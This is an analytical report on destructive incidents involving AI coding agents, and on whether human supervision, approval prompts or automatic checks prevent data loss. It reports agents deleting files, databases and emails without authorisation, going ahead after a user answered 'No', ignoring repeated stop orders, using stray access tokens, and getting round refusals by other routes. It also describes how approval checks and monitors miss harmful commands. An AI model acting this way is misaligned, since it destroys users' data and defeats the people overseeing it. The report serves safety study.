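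In at least one case, the user was asleep when Claude Code deleted 11 hours of results and restarted the job that had produced them. The description mentions "YOLO", which appears to be the name of an image recognition model rather than the permission mode. A search that used "YOLO" as a keyword for unattended runs would therefore have classified this incident correctly, but for the wrong reason.

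Most of the other descriptions give the command and the damage but not whether a person was present. That omission is reasonable in a study about file systems, which work the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

### Write access and supervision

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) recorded "observable indicators of agent autonomy" for each failure. They started with 16,586 GitHub issues from 13 repositories, including Claude Code's. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, which left 789. The first author and two annotators read these and confirmed 547, after removing setup errors, feature requests and bugs with no operational impact.

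Their labelling was more carefully tested than Zhong and colleagues'. The annotators trained together on 100 issues, then independently labelled sets of 30 and 39. Their agreement with the first author, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.93 and 1.00.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 60% of the failures as high or critical on a five-point severity scale. High (176 cases) means severe but recoverable with a lot of work, and critical (150 cases) means immediate and irreversible harm. Data was lost in 170 cases (31%). In 134 cases, the agent carried out what they call a destructive operation, an irreversible command that deletes data, code or system files without authorisation. In one of these, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session.

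The monthly figures fit a jump in mid-2025 better than a steady climb. The number of failure labels rose from 47 in June to 100 in July, then ranged from 99 to 182 a month until the data end in January 2026. One issue can carry several labels, and the labels cover every kind of failure, so the totals are only a rough measure of destructive incidents.

The autonomy indicators are write access, the agent's own use of tools, and the execution of terminal commands. An agent that deletes a folder shows all three whether its user approved the command, watched without approving it, or was away. The indicators distinguish agents from chatbots that only suggest code, but not supervised agents from unsupervised ones.

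One of Al Hasan and Biswas's main conclusions is that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy". Their evidence compares types of task, so it doesn't show that unattended agents do more damage. The damage was high or critical in 65% of failures at bug fixing and 68% of failures at setup and configuration, while more than half of the failures in documentation and optimisation work were milder. Tasks that require more changes to a system offer more chances to break it, whether or not anyone is watching. They also acknowledge that a collection of failures can't give the probability of failure for each task.

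The collection's closest category to supervision is "authorization bypass", with 100 cases in which an agent got around an access control or ran a command without the user's verification. This category doesn't measure whether a person was present, since a control can fail while the user is watching. In one case, a developer was using a list of offensive words to build a filter for usernames, and Claude Code objected to the list. The developer chose "No" when asked about the change, but the agent deleted the code anyway. The collection therefore includes at least one loss that occurred after a person who was present had answered a prompt, but it doesn't count such cases.

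A third collection, *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), covers 62 agent failures from incident databases, company postmortems and security disclosures. It links 69% of them to a "supervisory" layer, meaning the safeguards that concern how people oversee agents. Oversight can fail because nobody was there or because somebody approved a bad command, and the 69% doesn't separate the two. Many of the failures are also attacks through injected instructions, which the definition of a destructive incident excludes. Neither this figure nor the Agent Incident Registry's grades, which cover only approval, can be used to estimate how often a person was present.

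### The range, and how to narrow it

A person was present in at least three of Zhong and colleagues' 158 confirmed incidents and absent from at least one. With no assumptions about the rest, the share with a person present could be anywhere from 2% to 99%.

The lower bound rises if we assume that every unattended incident involved automatic approval and that the researchers labeled every such case. At most 80 of the 158 incidents could then have been unattended, so at least 78, or 49%, would have had a person present. The upper bound stays near 100% because people can watch a run that needs no approval, which gives the range of about half to nearly all.

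The first assumption is plausible, since an agent that has to wait for approval gets little done when nobody is there. But it fails for products that write to the project without asking. The second fails whenever a victim didn't mention the permission setting. If a third of the 78 incidents were unattended, the minimum share of incidents with a person present would fall from 49% to 33%. The collections therefore give some reason to doubt that nearly all reported losses happened with nobody there, but they can't rule it out.

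Adding the failures Al Hasan and Biswas collected wouldn't narrow the range, because those reports are missing the same detail. Some events may also appear in both studies, since both draw on Claude Code's issue tracker. The eleven well-known cases give a narrower strict range, 27% to 100%, because three of them clearly had a person in the session, but they are a worse sample in other ways.

At least one product's bug report form has no field for the permission setting or for whether the user was watching. In the forum post *Cursor deleted 100GB of files from my computer*, the user filled in the form's fields for the feature, the steps to reproduce the problem, the operating system and the version. The user selected "Background Agent" as the feature, which may mean the run was unattended, but people can also follow a background agent's work.

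Four more details would usually be enough to classify a case:

- the permission mode when the destructive command ran, including any standing permissions
- whether a prompt appeared for that command, and how the user answered
- the time of the command, and the time of the user's last input before it
- whether the user was following the output, in their own words

A product could log the first three automatically. If the command ran at 2:14 a.m. and the user last typed something at 11:40 the previous evening, the run was probably unattended. If they typed something 20 seconds earlier, they were probably there. A ten-minute gap could mean either, so the user's own account is still necessary. The time of discovery is a poor substitute because it can come long after the run. In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, a developer asked Claude Code to set up a small database and learned six months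 later, from a $2,400 bill, that it had chosen an expensive one.

Researchers could ask the people who filed the existing reports whether anyone was present, instead of waiting for better forms. If reporters answered for all of a random 50 of the 158 incidents, the share with a person present would be known to within about 14 percentage points. Answers for a random sample of 158 from a larger pool would narrow that to about 8. These estimates would be accurate only if people who had walked away were as willing to say so as people who had stayed.

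## What a person in the session can prevent

Reports of losses rarely make clear whether anyone was watching, so they can't show how much a watcher would have helped. Experiments and usage data are better evidence because they record what people do when they can step in. A user can prevent damage by refusing a command, but only if they read the prompt. They can also answer the agent's questions, if it asks any, or interrupt the run, if the damage is slow enough to stop.

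### Refusing a command

The most direct evidence on refusals is an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

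The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

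For a company considering both safeguards, the second column shows that the testers and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. They refused only 6, so the commands that got past the check were probably harder for people to spot too.

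Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after answering enough harmless ones. But Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

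The 13.6% may not hold for real users. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the figure in an announcement explaining why that product should become the default. The testers also had none of their own files at stake. Someone whose family photos are on the disk has more reason to read a prompt, which would make the figure too low.

The inserted commands could make the detection rate too high, because a dangerous command unrelated to the task should stand out, while a real one often follows from what the agent has been doing. Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code destroy his course platform after following its reasoning and finding it logical. We don't know which of these biases is larger.

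It's also unclear how many of the 143 refusals came from recognising the danger, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of prompts. If the testers refused at that rate regardless of content, about 32 of the 143 refusals (3% of 1,053) would have happened by chance.

The obvious dangers in the inserted commands may also make the check look more effective than it is. It let through 11% of those commands but 17% of the 52 real actions in Anthropic's earlier test. Willison accepted that asking people for constant approval doesn't make them safe, but pointed out that the 11% the check missed would still have gone ahead.

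### What approval rates show

In real use, people approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. The company takes the August figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate is weak evidence on its own that users approve prompts without reading them. Suppose 5 out of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A user who reads every prompt and refuses only those 5 approves 99.5% of them, and a user who reads nothing approves 100%. Either kind of user could have an approval rate of 97% if they also refused some prompts for other reasons, such as disliking the agent's approach. The change since March is just as hard to interpret, because the rate would also rise if better models proposed fewer bad commands.

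People are much more critical of plans. Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans. A plan comes once per task and is in plain language, so it is easier to review than a long series of shell commands. The review is also a natural time to ask for something different, so many of the rejections probably have nothing to do with danger.

Reviewing plans might have prevented some of the well-known losses. Grigorev could have seen a plan to destroy everything in the Terraform record, though he might have approved that too. In the December 2025 cleanup of an old project, a plan would not have shown the "~/" at the end of the command, because the mistake was only in the command.

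Independent research also finds that people approve commands without much attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. That figure would include a developer who often approves file reads without close review but carefully checks every delete command. The developers described their own habits, and the sample came from LinkedIn, referrals and the survey platform Prolific, so it doesn't represent developers in general.

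In the survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This doesn't support the idea that people will read prompts once they know the risk. It also doesn't show that warnings backfire, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more casually.

Users may keep approving an agent's actions without having come to trust it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Someone with a deadline may approve a command they would otherwise have questioned.

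### What a prompt leaves out

Even a user who reads every prompt sees only the command, not its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step. Whoever approves it approves everything in the script, which the prompt doesn't show.

Automatic checks have the same problem, which suggests that inattention isn't the whole explanation. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compared six systems. Five decide from text such as the command, and the sixth, CAPER, also gets a report of what the command does. The tests included a set of tasks called SABER and another set in which the damage to files was hidden.

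| Approval system | Share of tasks harmed |
|---|---|
| **SABER tasks** | |
| None | 19.7% |
| Five systems that judge text | 14.8% to 18.8% |
| CAPER | 6.7% |
| **Tasks with hidden file effects, in Claude Code** | |
| Built-in automatic check | 62.7% |
| CAPER in its place | 6.9% |

CAPER is the study's own system, so this comparison needs the same caution as Anthropic's. But the second part kept the agent and approving model the same, so the extra information probably explains much of the difference.

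Being stricter also can't make up for the missing information. When the study's approver worked without the effects report, it blocked more of the harmful commands than most of the methods it was compared with, but it also blocked 61.8% of the commands in harmless versions of the same tasks. With the report, it blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the harmless ones. A person who refused anything suspicious would similarly block many harmless commands, and the agent would soon be unable to do its job.

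Refusing a command may also fail to stop what the agent is trying to do. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests and then watched the agent carry on by another route. They couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had tried to set. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, shell commands could also bypass the limits on a product's built-in tools. For example, an agent that could not delete a file with the built-in tool could use "rm" instead.

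A refusal protects data best when the user also explains it, because "no" alone blocks only one command. Adding "that folder holds the only copy" gives the agent a reason that also applies to later commands, though this works only if the model follows the instruction.

### Answering a question

Questions from the agent could be a better use of a user's attention than permission prompts. They are rarer and in plain language, and the agent can use them to learn something only the user knows.

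Anthropic's work on its automatic check shows how useful that knowledge could be. In most of the real actions that the check wrongly allowed, it had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. In one example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the version on the server. The check had to infer whether the request covered a force-push, when the user could have settled the question in one word.

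Claude Code does ask questions. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, researchers used Claude to classify 500,000 completed turns in interactive sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. The most common reasons for Claude to stop itself were:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
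- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to ask for missing passwords, tokens or access (12%)
- to get approval before taking an action (11%)

Claude stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of when it is uncertain, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

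These figures can't show how many losses the questions prevented, because they leave out the turns in which Claude should have asked and didn't. In one such case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent looked through the jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

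In another case from the log, an agent hit a login error and began searching files for other access tokens without asking. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database also used a stray token. If it had asked before using the token, the company could have refused, provided someone was there to answer. Because the token let the agent continue, nothing forced it to stop and ask.

A user who is present can resolve an agent's uncertainty by answering its questions, but the agent has to detect the uncertainty before it will ask about it. Gemini CLI had wrongly treated the failed command as successful, so it had no reason to ask Anuraag Gupta whether his new folder existed.

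*CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to decide when to ask for clarification and tests them on a mix of vague and complete instructions. Its agent asked in 85.6% of the vague cases, the highest rate among the methods compared, but went ahead without asking in about one in seven. Across all instructions, it judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of cases. Because this is lower than its rate on vague instructions, the agent must have asked needlessly about more than 16% of the complete ones.

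Needless questions could tire users the way permission prompts do. An agent that checks with its user before every small decision will also ask before a disastrous one, but by then the user may be answering "yes" without reading.

Other tests focus on the start of a job. *ClarEval* (2026) gives eleven coding agents ambiguous instructions, scores whether they bring up missing requirements before they write code, and penalises redundant questions. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives 100 projects with incomplete requirements to nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Another model plays the client, and each agent finishes asking its questions before its work is judged.

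The situation in SWE-Clar is quite different from those in which agents destroy data. The software is new, so the agent has no live database to mistake for a test one. In many of the reported losses, the user's request was clear enough, and the uncertainty arose later, when the agent found an unexpected token or a folder with a strange name. A model could be good at asking a client about requirements and still not check what a folder contains.

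### Interrupting a run

A user who is watching an agent and sees something wrong has to interrupt it. Anthropic found that users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. The experienced users also let the agent run without approval more often. Anthropic suggests that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. If so, some users who turn off approval prompts are still watching the agent.

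The rates show that many users are present at least some of the time, but they are much weaker evidence that interruptions prevent losses. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or correct something in about 3 out of 100 turns, and most of those corrections probably concern ordinary coding mistakes.

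A higher rate could also mean that experienced users give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because better models needed less correction or because they were watching less closely, and the count doesn't show which.

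An interruption's chance of saving anything depends mainly on speed. People need about a quarter of a second to press a key when a light comes on. To stop a deletion, they also have to read the command, work out what it will do and decide that it is wrong, which takes several seconds even for someone already looking at the screen. A delete command can finish in less than one second, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

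Without an approval prompt, the command has usually started by the time the user can read it. The best chance to stop a fast deletion is therefore earlier, when the agent writes that it is about to clear out a folder. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, and many people could follow one to the end. But by January 2026, one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people would read the output closely for that long.

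People overseeing an agent also tend to pay attention when something visibly goes wrong. In interviews and other early work for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, participants often decided whether to check further based on whether the software visibly worked. They said failures could "snap" them back to attention. Relying on visible failures works badly for deletions, because the Unix delete command normally prints nothing when it succeeds. The first visible sign may be an error from another program that can no longer find its files.

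A user who reacts in time still needs a working stop control. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. They distinguish a lack of time to intervene from an intervention that goes wrong, because the user could have done different things in each case. Both failures occurred whether users took part in each step or the agent took the lead. The incidents range from chatbot conversations to deleted databases, so the study doesn't show how common either failure is among destructive incidents.

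### The OpenClaw mailbox deletion

The best-documented failure to stop an agent happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini and sending it instructions from her phone through a messaging app.

Yue had tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox for weeks, and it had worked well. She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so.

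The real inbox was much larger, and its size caused the agent to lose Yue's instruction to wait. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the program replaces older material with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. Yue concluded that the summary had left out that instruction, so the agent had only the task of clearing up the inbox.

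Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and described her screenshot of what followed. At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands. A comment in one of them described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. In another comment, the agent planned to keep looping until all the old mail was gone.

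None of the three orders worked. Yue ran to the Mac mini and stopped the agent by killing all the processes there. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

OpenClaw already had a stop command, but Yue's wording didn't trigger it. The program itself ends the run when it receives certain messages, without leaving the decision to the model. Commenters told Yue that a message containing only "stop" would have worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. OpenClaw's (2026) release notes for a test version dated 24 February add "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list of these messages, so neither could have triggered a stop when Yue sent them. The third phrase she sent is also on the current list, but it's unclear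 when it was added.

Other messages go to the model as ordinary text. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* says that, by default, they guide the run "at the next model boundary", meaning the next time the program calls the model. If OpenClaw handled messages the same way in February, Yue's orders had to wait for the current command to finish, and the model could then ignore them. A message that ended the run would have looked the same on Yue's phone as one the model could ignore.

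The account depends mostly on Yue's own posts and screenshot. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) makes a weaker claim than the headlines, recording only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. The commands in the screenshot refer to Gmail and its trash, where Google normally keeps messages for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover any deleted emails.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", and she could have set the agent up more safely. She had given the order to wait in the chat, where compaction could remove it, rather than in OpenClaw's memory file, which survives compaction. The agent added the rule to that file afterwards. Zhong and colleagues found that compaction had also removed an instruction from the agent's working text in 28 of their 290 reports.

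But a rule in a memory file is only text, and the model may not follow it. A permission prompt would have protected the mailbox better, because the program would have held the first delete command until Yue answered. She might have approved it out of habit, but that seems unlikely with the explicit order to wait still fresh in her mind.

The user was watching this run, noticed the problem as it happened, and tried to stop it within a minute or so. Her presence probably saved some mail, since the agent had planned to continue until all the old mail was gone. But the agent still removed hundreds of emails while she was trying to stop it.

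### Which losses a person can prevent

The value of having someone there depends on how the loss happens.

| How the loss happens | Example | What a present person can do |
|---|---|---|
| The command is visibly wrong | "~/" at the end of a delete command | Refuse it, if a prompt appears and they read it |
| The command looks right but has a hidden effect | Gupta's file moves | Little, unless they check the files themselves |
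| The user shares the agent's mistake | Grigorev and the Terraform record | Little, because they agree with the command |
| The agent guesses when it should ask | The access token at PocketOS | Answer, if the agent or product asks |
| A fast deletion runs without a prompt | A home directory gone in seconds | Almost nothing once it starts |
| A deletion continues for minutes or hours | Yue's mailbox | Save the rest, if the stop control works |

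In half of these rows, the person can prevent the damage only if they are asked something before it begins. Requiring a person's presence alone would help mainly with slow deletions. Adding prompts would also cover visibly wrong commands, but only when people read the prompts.

Anthropic's experiment allows a rough estimate of how many losses those refusals prevent, assuming that each loss comes from one dangerous command, that refusing the command always prevents the loss, and that people help in no other way. If users refuse 13.6% of such commands, approved runs would still have 86.4% of the losses expected in bypass mode. Unattended runs in bypass mode would then be about 1.16 times as risky as approved runs (1 ÷ 0.864). With the 17% refusal rate from early in a session, the relative risk would be 1.2, and with the 5% rate from after 50 prompts, it would be 1.05.

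Unattended runs would be twice as risky as attended ones only if users refused half of all dangerous commands. People working on their own files might refuse that many when the danger is visible, since they have more to lose than paid testers. They are much less likely to do so when the approval prompt shows only "python3 setup.py".

An automatic check let through 11% of the commands in Anthropic's experiment, while the testers let through 86.4%. On those commands, an unattended run with the check would therefore have about an eighth of the risk of an approved run without it. That advantage could shrink or disappear when the command doesn't reveal the damage, as the check failed to prevent harm in most of the tasks with hidden file effects.

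## Supervised and unsupervised runs compared, and what else differs between them

No published field data give the loss rate both with and without a person present. Two comparisons come close, but their results conflict. In Anthropic's data, serious harm was more common under manual approval than under an automatic check. In the Agent Incident Registry, it was most common among fully autonomous systems. Neither comparison separates the effect of supervision from the effects of other differences between the groups. The evidence on access is better. When researchers rebuilt reported incidents without the hazard blamed in the reports, the harm almost disappeared, even though nobody was supervising.

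### Anthropic's flagged sessions

In its August 2026 announcement about auto mode, Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions from May and June. Its safety pipeline had flagged all the sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model then re-graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of the harm, where 0 is a reversible local action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that a deletion the user wanted wouldn't count against the agent.

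Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages aren't loss rates, because they leave out all the sessions that the pipeline didn't flag. To get the rate of flagged harm per session, we'd need another number:

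harm per session = share of sessions flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm

Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions the pipeline flags in each mode. If it flags 1% in both modes, 10,000 manual sessions contain about 6 harmful ones and 10,000 auto mode sessions contain about 2. If it flags 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto mode sessions, the auto mode figure rises to about 7. Auto mode has the higher rate of harmful sessions if the pipeline flags its sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. It's unclear what triggers a flag, but the flagging rates could easily differ. For example, if an attempted deletion triggers a flag even when the check blocks it, many flagged auto mode sessions would involve no loss, which would lower auto mode's 2.4%.

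The users in the two groups probably differed too. Auto mode became the default only in mid-August, so people had to choose it in May and June. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If users were already doing this in the spring, the manual group would contain more of the work where a mistake can reach severity 7.

The label "manually approved" may also overstate how much a person approved. By June, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a standing permission for shell commands, and many of those permissions allowed practically anything. In a manual session, a dangerous command covered by such a permission runs without a prompt. Auto mode ignores the broadest permissions and sends the command to the check. Some of the gap could therefore come from standing permissions rather than from people approving commands they should have refused.

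The gap is also much smaller than in Anthropic's experiment, where the paid testers let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did. Among the flagged sessions, the ratio was 2.6. Real users may be more careful than the testers, or real mistakes may be harder for the check to recognise. The flagging could also have raised or lowered the ratio.

None of this measures the effect of having someone present. A developer may follow an auto mode session closely or leave it unattended, and Anthropic's comparison counts both in the same group. The comparison also excludes bypass mode, in which 25% of interactive sessions start, so it can't be used to estimate how often that mode goes wrong.

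Even a company with complete logs may struggle to measure something this rare. OpenAI used real internal traffic to test how often its reviewer agent interrupts work, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that needed to leave the sandbox. That traffic contained too few dangerous cases to test safety, so OpenAI had to add synthetic ones.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 8% of registry records about systems that ask for approval and in 54% of records about fully autonomous ones, but they conclude that this pattern doesn't establish an effect of autonomy. The percentages are based on the 336 of the registry's 487 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action.

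Their published counts, in the table below, show why. "Field records" are either accidents with no attacker or attacks observed in the wild. "Research records" are flaws that researchers disclosed to a vendor or demonstrated themselves.

| Autonomy in the event | Field records with real harm | Research records with real harm | All records with real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 7 of 83 (8%) |
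| Approval-gated | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 40 of 169 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Research records almost never involve real harm, because researchers who find a flaw usually report it before anyone gets hurt. Field records almost always do, since people rarely write about near misses. Research accounts for 23 of the 25 approval-gated records, but only 26 of the 59 fully autonomous ones. The approval-gated group's harm rate is only 8% mainly because so many of its records come from research.

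The gap disappears among field records alone, where both approval-gated records and 30 of the 33 fully autonomous ones involve real harm. Kumar and colleagues also calculated what the shares would be if every autonomy group in the full registry had the same mix of sources. From assistants to fully autonomous systems, the adjusted shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. The 41% for approval-gated systems depends on three field records, so even the adjusted comparison is very imprecise.

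As with the well-known cases, more records wouldn't help without a count of runs. If approval prevented nine out of ten losses, the registry would contain fewer losses from approval-gated systems, but the share of their field records with harm would stay close to 100%. Having just two field records could mean that approval works very well, that few people used such systems, or that few of the losses became public.

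Kumar and colleagues' labeling method could also make approval look better than it is. They label each event by the authority the agent exercised, regardless of how the product was designed. If a command should have triggered an approval prompt but didn't, they would probably label the event semi-autonomous and so count a failure of the approval system against semi-autonomous operation.

Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, so they had a commercial reason to present the 54% as a warning about autonomy. They declined to, which makes their reading of the figure more credible.

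### Ordinary coding sessions

Logs of ordinary work include sessions that went well, which incident collections lack. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories. It doesn't separate sessions by permission mode or by whether anyone was watching. Its only related split is between agents in a code editor and agents in a terminal.

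They counted a failure only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. They found 16,118 such episodes, of which 90.5% made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust without damaging anything. Only 11 involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent changed a cloud service's settings and destroyed an app's existing user data. After the developer complained, an error message showed that the agent's next change would have deleted the user pool again.

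Eleven cases in 20,574 sessions is about 1 in 1,900. This is one of the few figures for serious damage that come with a denominator, but it is very rough. The model that labelled the episodes matched the human labels for severity only 64% of the time. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with another model, they reported only that such damage stayed below 2% of episodes, so the rate could be much higher than the original 0.07%. The 11 cases also include harm other than lost data, such as publishing a release without confirmation.

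Calculated from the published percentages, five of the 11 cases came from 12,231 editor sessions and six from 8,343 terminal sessions. The rate is higher in the terminal, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. The two groups also differ in more than supervision. Tang and colleagues warn that they used different agents for different tasks, and that the difference in rates isn't a causal effect of where the agent ran.

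The study concludes that safety currently depends on developers catching mistakes. In 91.5% of the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. But this figure was almost bound to be high, because the study counted an episode only if the developer objected. It therefore left out mistakes that an agent noticed and repaired before anyone complained. It also missed unattended losses where the user returned, found the files gone and closed the session without commenting.

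### What else differs between the runs

A fair comparison needs supervised and unsupervised runs that are otherwise alike. In practice they differ in at least four ways that could affect how often something goes wrong.

Task difficulty could bias the comparison in either direction. People may stay with a hard repair to a live system and leave an agent alone with routine work. They may also start the largest jobs in the evening to avoid sitting through them. The engineering company Nuro, for example, uses auto mode for overnight research agents that try to improve test scores and return finished code for review in the morning. A mistake there would probably ruin an experiment, while the same mistake on a payment system could lose customers' records.

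Anthropic found that experienced users used fully automatic approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experience may make losses less likely, since experienced users have had time to learn which instructions work and to set up backups, but it may also increase the risk if they trust the agent with harder tasks and more passwords.

Long runs give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If each command has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying something, a run of 50 commands has a 0.5% chance of a loss and a run of 500 has about a 5% chance. Unattended runs could therefore have ten times the loss rate per run without being more dangerous per command. Whether to correct for run length depends on why the unattended runs are longer. If a job needs 500 commands either way, splitting it into ten supervised runs with the same risk per command doesn't make it safer,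 so the fair comparison is per command. If people give agents 500 commands' worth of work only because nobody has to approve them, unattended operation causes the extra losses.

Access to live systems may be the most important difference. Suppose 1% of runs with this access end in a loss, compared with 0.1% of other runs, and supervision has no effect. If 80% of supervised runs have this access but only 20% of unsupervised ones do, the supervised runs have a loss rate of 0.82% and the unsupervised ones 0.28%. Supervision would then appear to nearly triple the risk, a bigger gap than Anthropic found among its flagged sessions.

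The bias could also go the other way, because some products remove supervision and access limits together. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports of GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files. The company found that this happened most often in Codex's full access mode, with no sandbox and no automatic review. The model had tried to point $HOME, the variable that stores the home directory's path, at a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

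A sandbox that protected the home directory would have stopped the deletion with nobody watching, so the incident isn't clear evidence against unattended operation. Sottiaux also doesn't say how many runs there were in each mode, so "most often" could partly reflect how many people use full access. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. People whose work needs wide access therefore have a reason to turn the sandbox off, whatever they think about supervision.

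The product an agent runs in also matters. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 500 harmless tasks in which it was easy to overstep. In one, the agent had to tidy a folder that contained some junk and the only copy of a set of live passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an agent program that tends to ask before continuing. Across three models, OpenHands completed 75% of tasks and Claude Code 70%, so doing less work doesn't explain OpenHands' lower rate, although its figures leave out runs that timed out.

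The 27.7% figure comes from a benchmark and counts overstepping of any kind, including reading private files as well as deleting things, so it doesn't measure how often data is lost. The two programs also differ in more than their tendency to ask. But they used the same model on the same tasks, so a comparison between users of different products could find a huge gap that has nothing to do with whether anyone is watching.

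Random assignment would remove most of these differences. A company could switch approval on or off at random for volunteers and count the losses in each group. If serious damage occurs in 1 in 1,900 sessions, the company would need about 44,000 sessions per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. That is probably feasible for a company with a popular agent, though it is a lot for a university. Anthropic's change of default in August could serve as a weaker substitute, since it changed the mode for people who had never chosen one. Comparing their losses before and after the change would avoid some of the self-selection, but it would measure the effect of the automatic check rather than of a person's presence.

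### Rebuilding incidents without the hazard

For ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents offline in two versions to test the causes given in incident reports. One version contains the suspected hazard, and the control has the same task without it. Code inspects the files or the database after each run to decide whether harm occurred, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

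In the Replit rebuild, a user asks the agent during a code freeze to fix a demo app's broken search for executives. According to the project's documentation, testing and the live app share a database. The test setup recreates the table of executives, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes all 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

The models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. This result supports Replit's decision, after the deletion, to separate its test and live databases.

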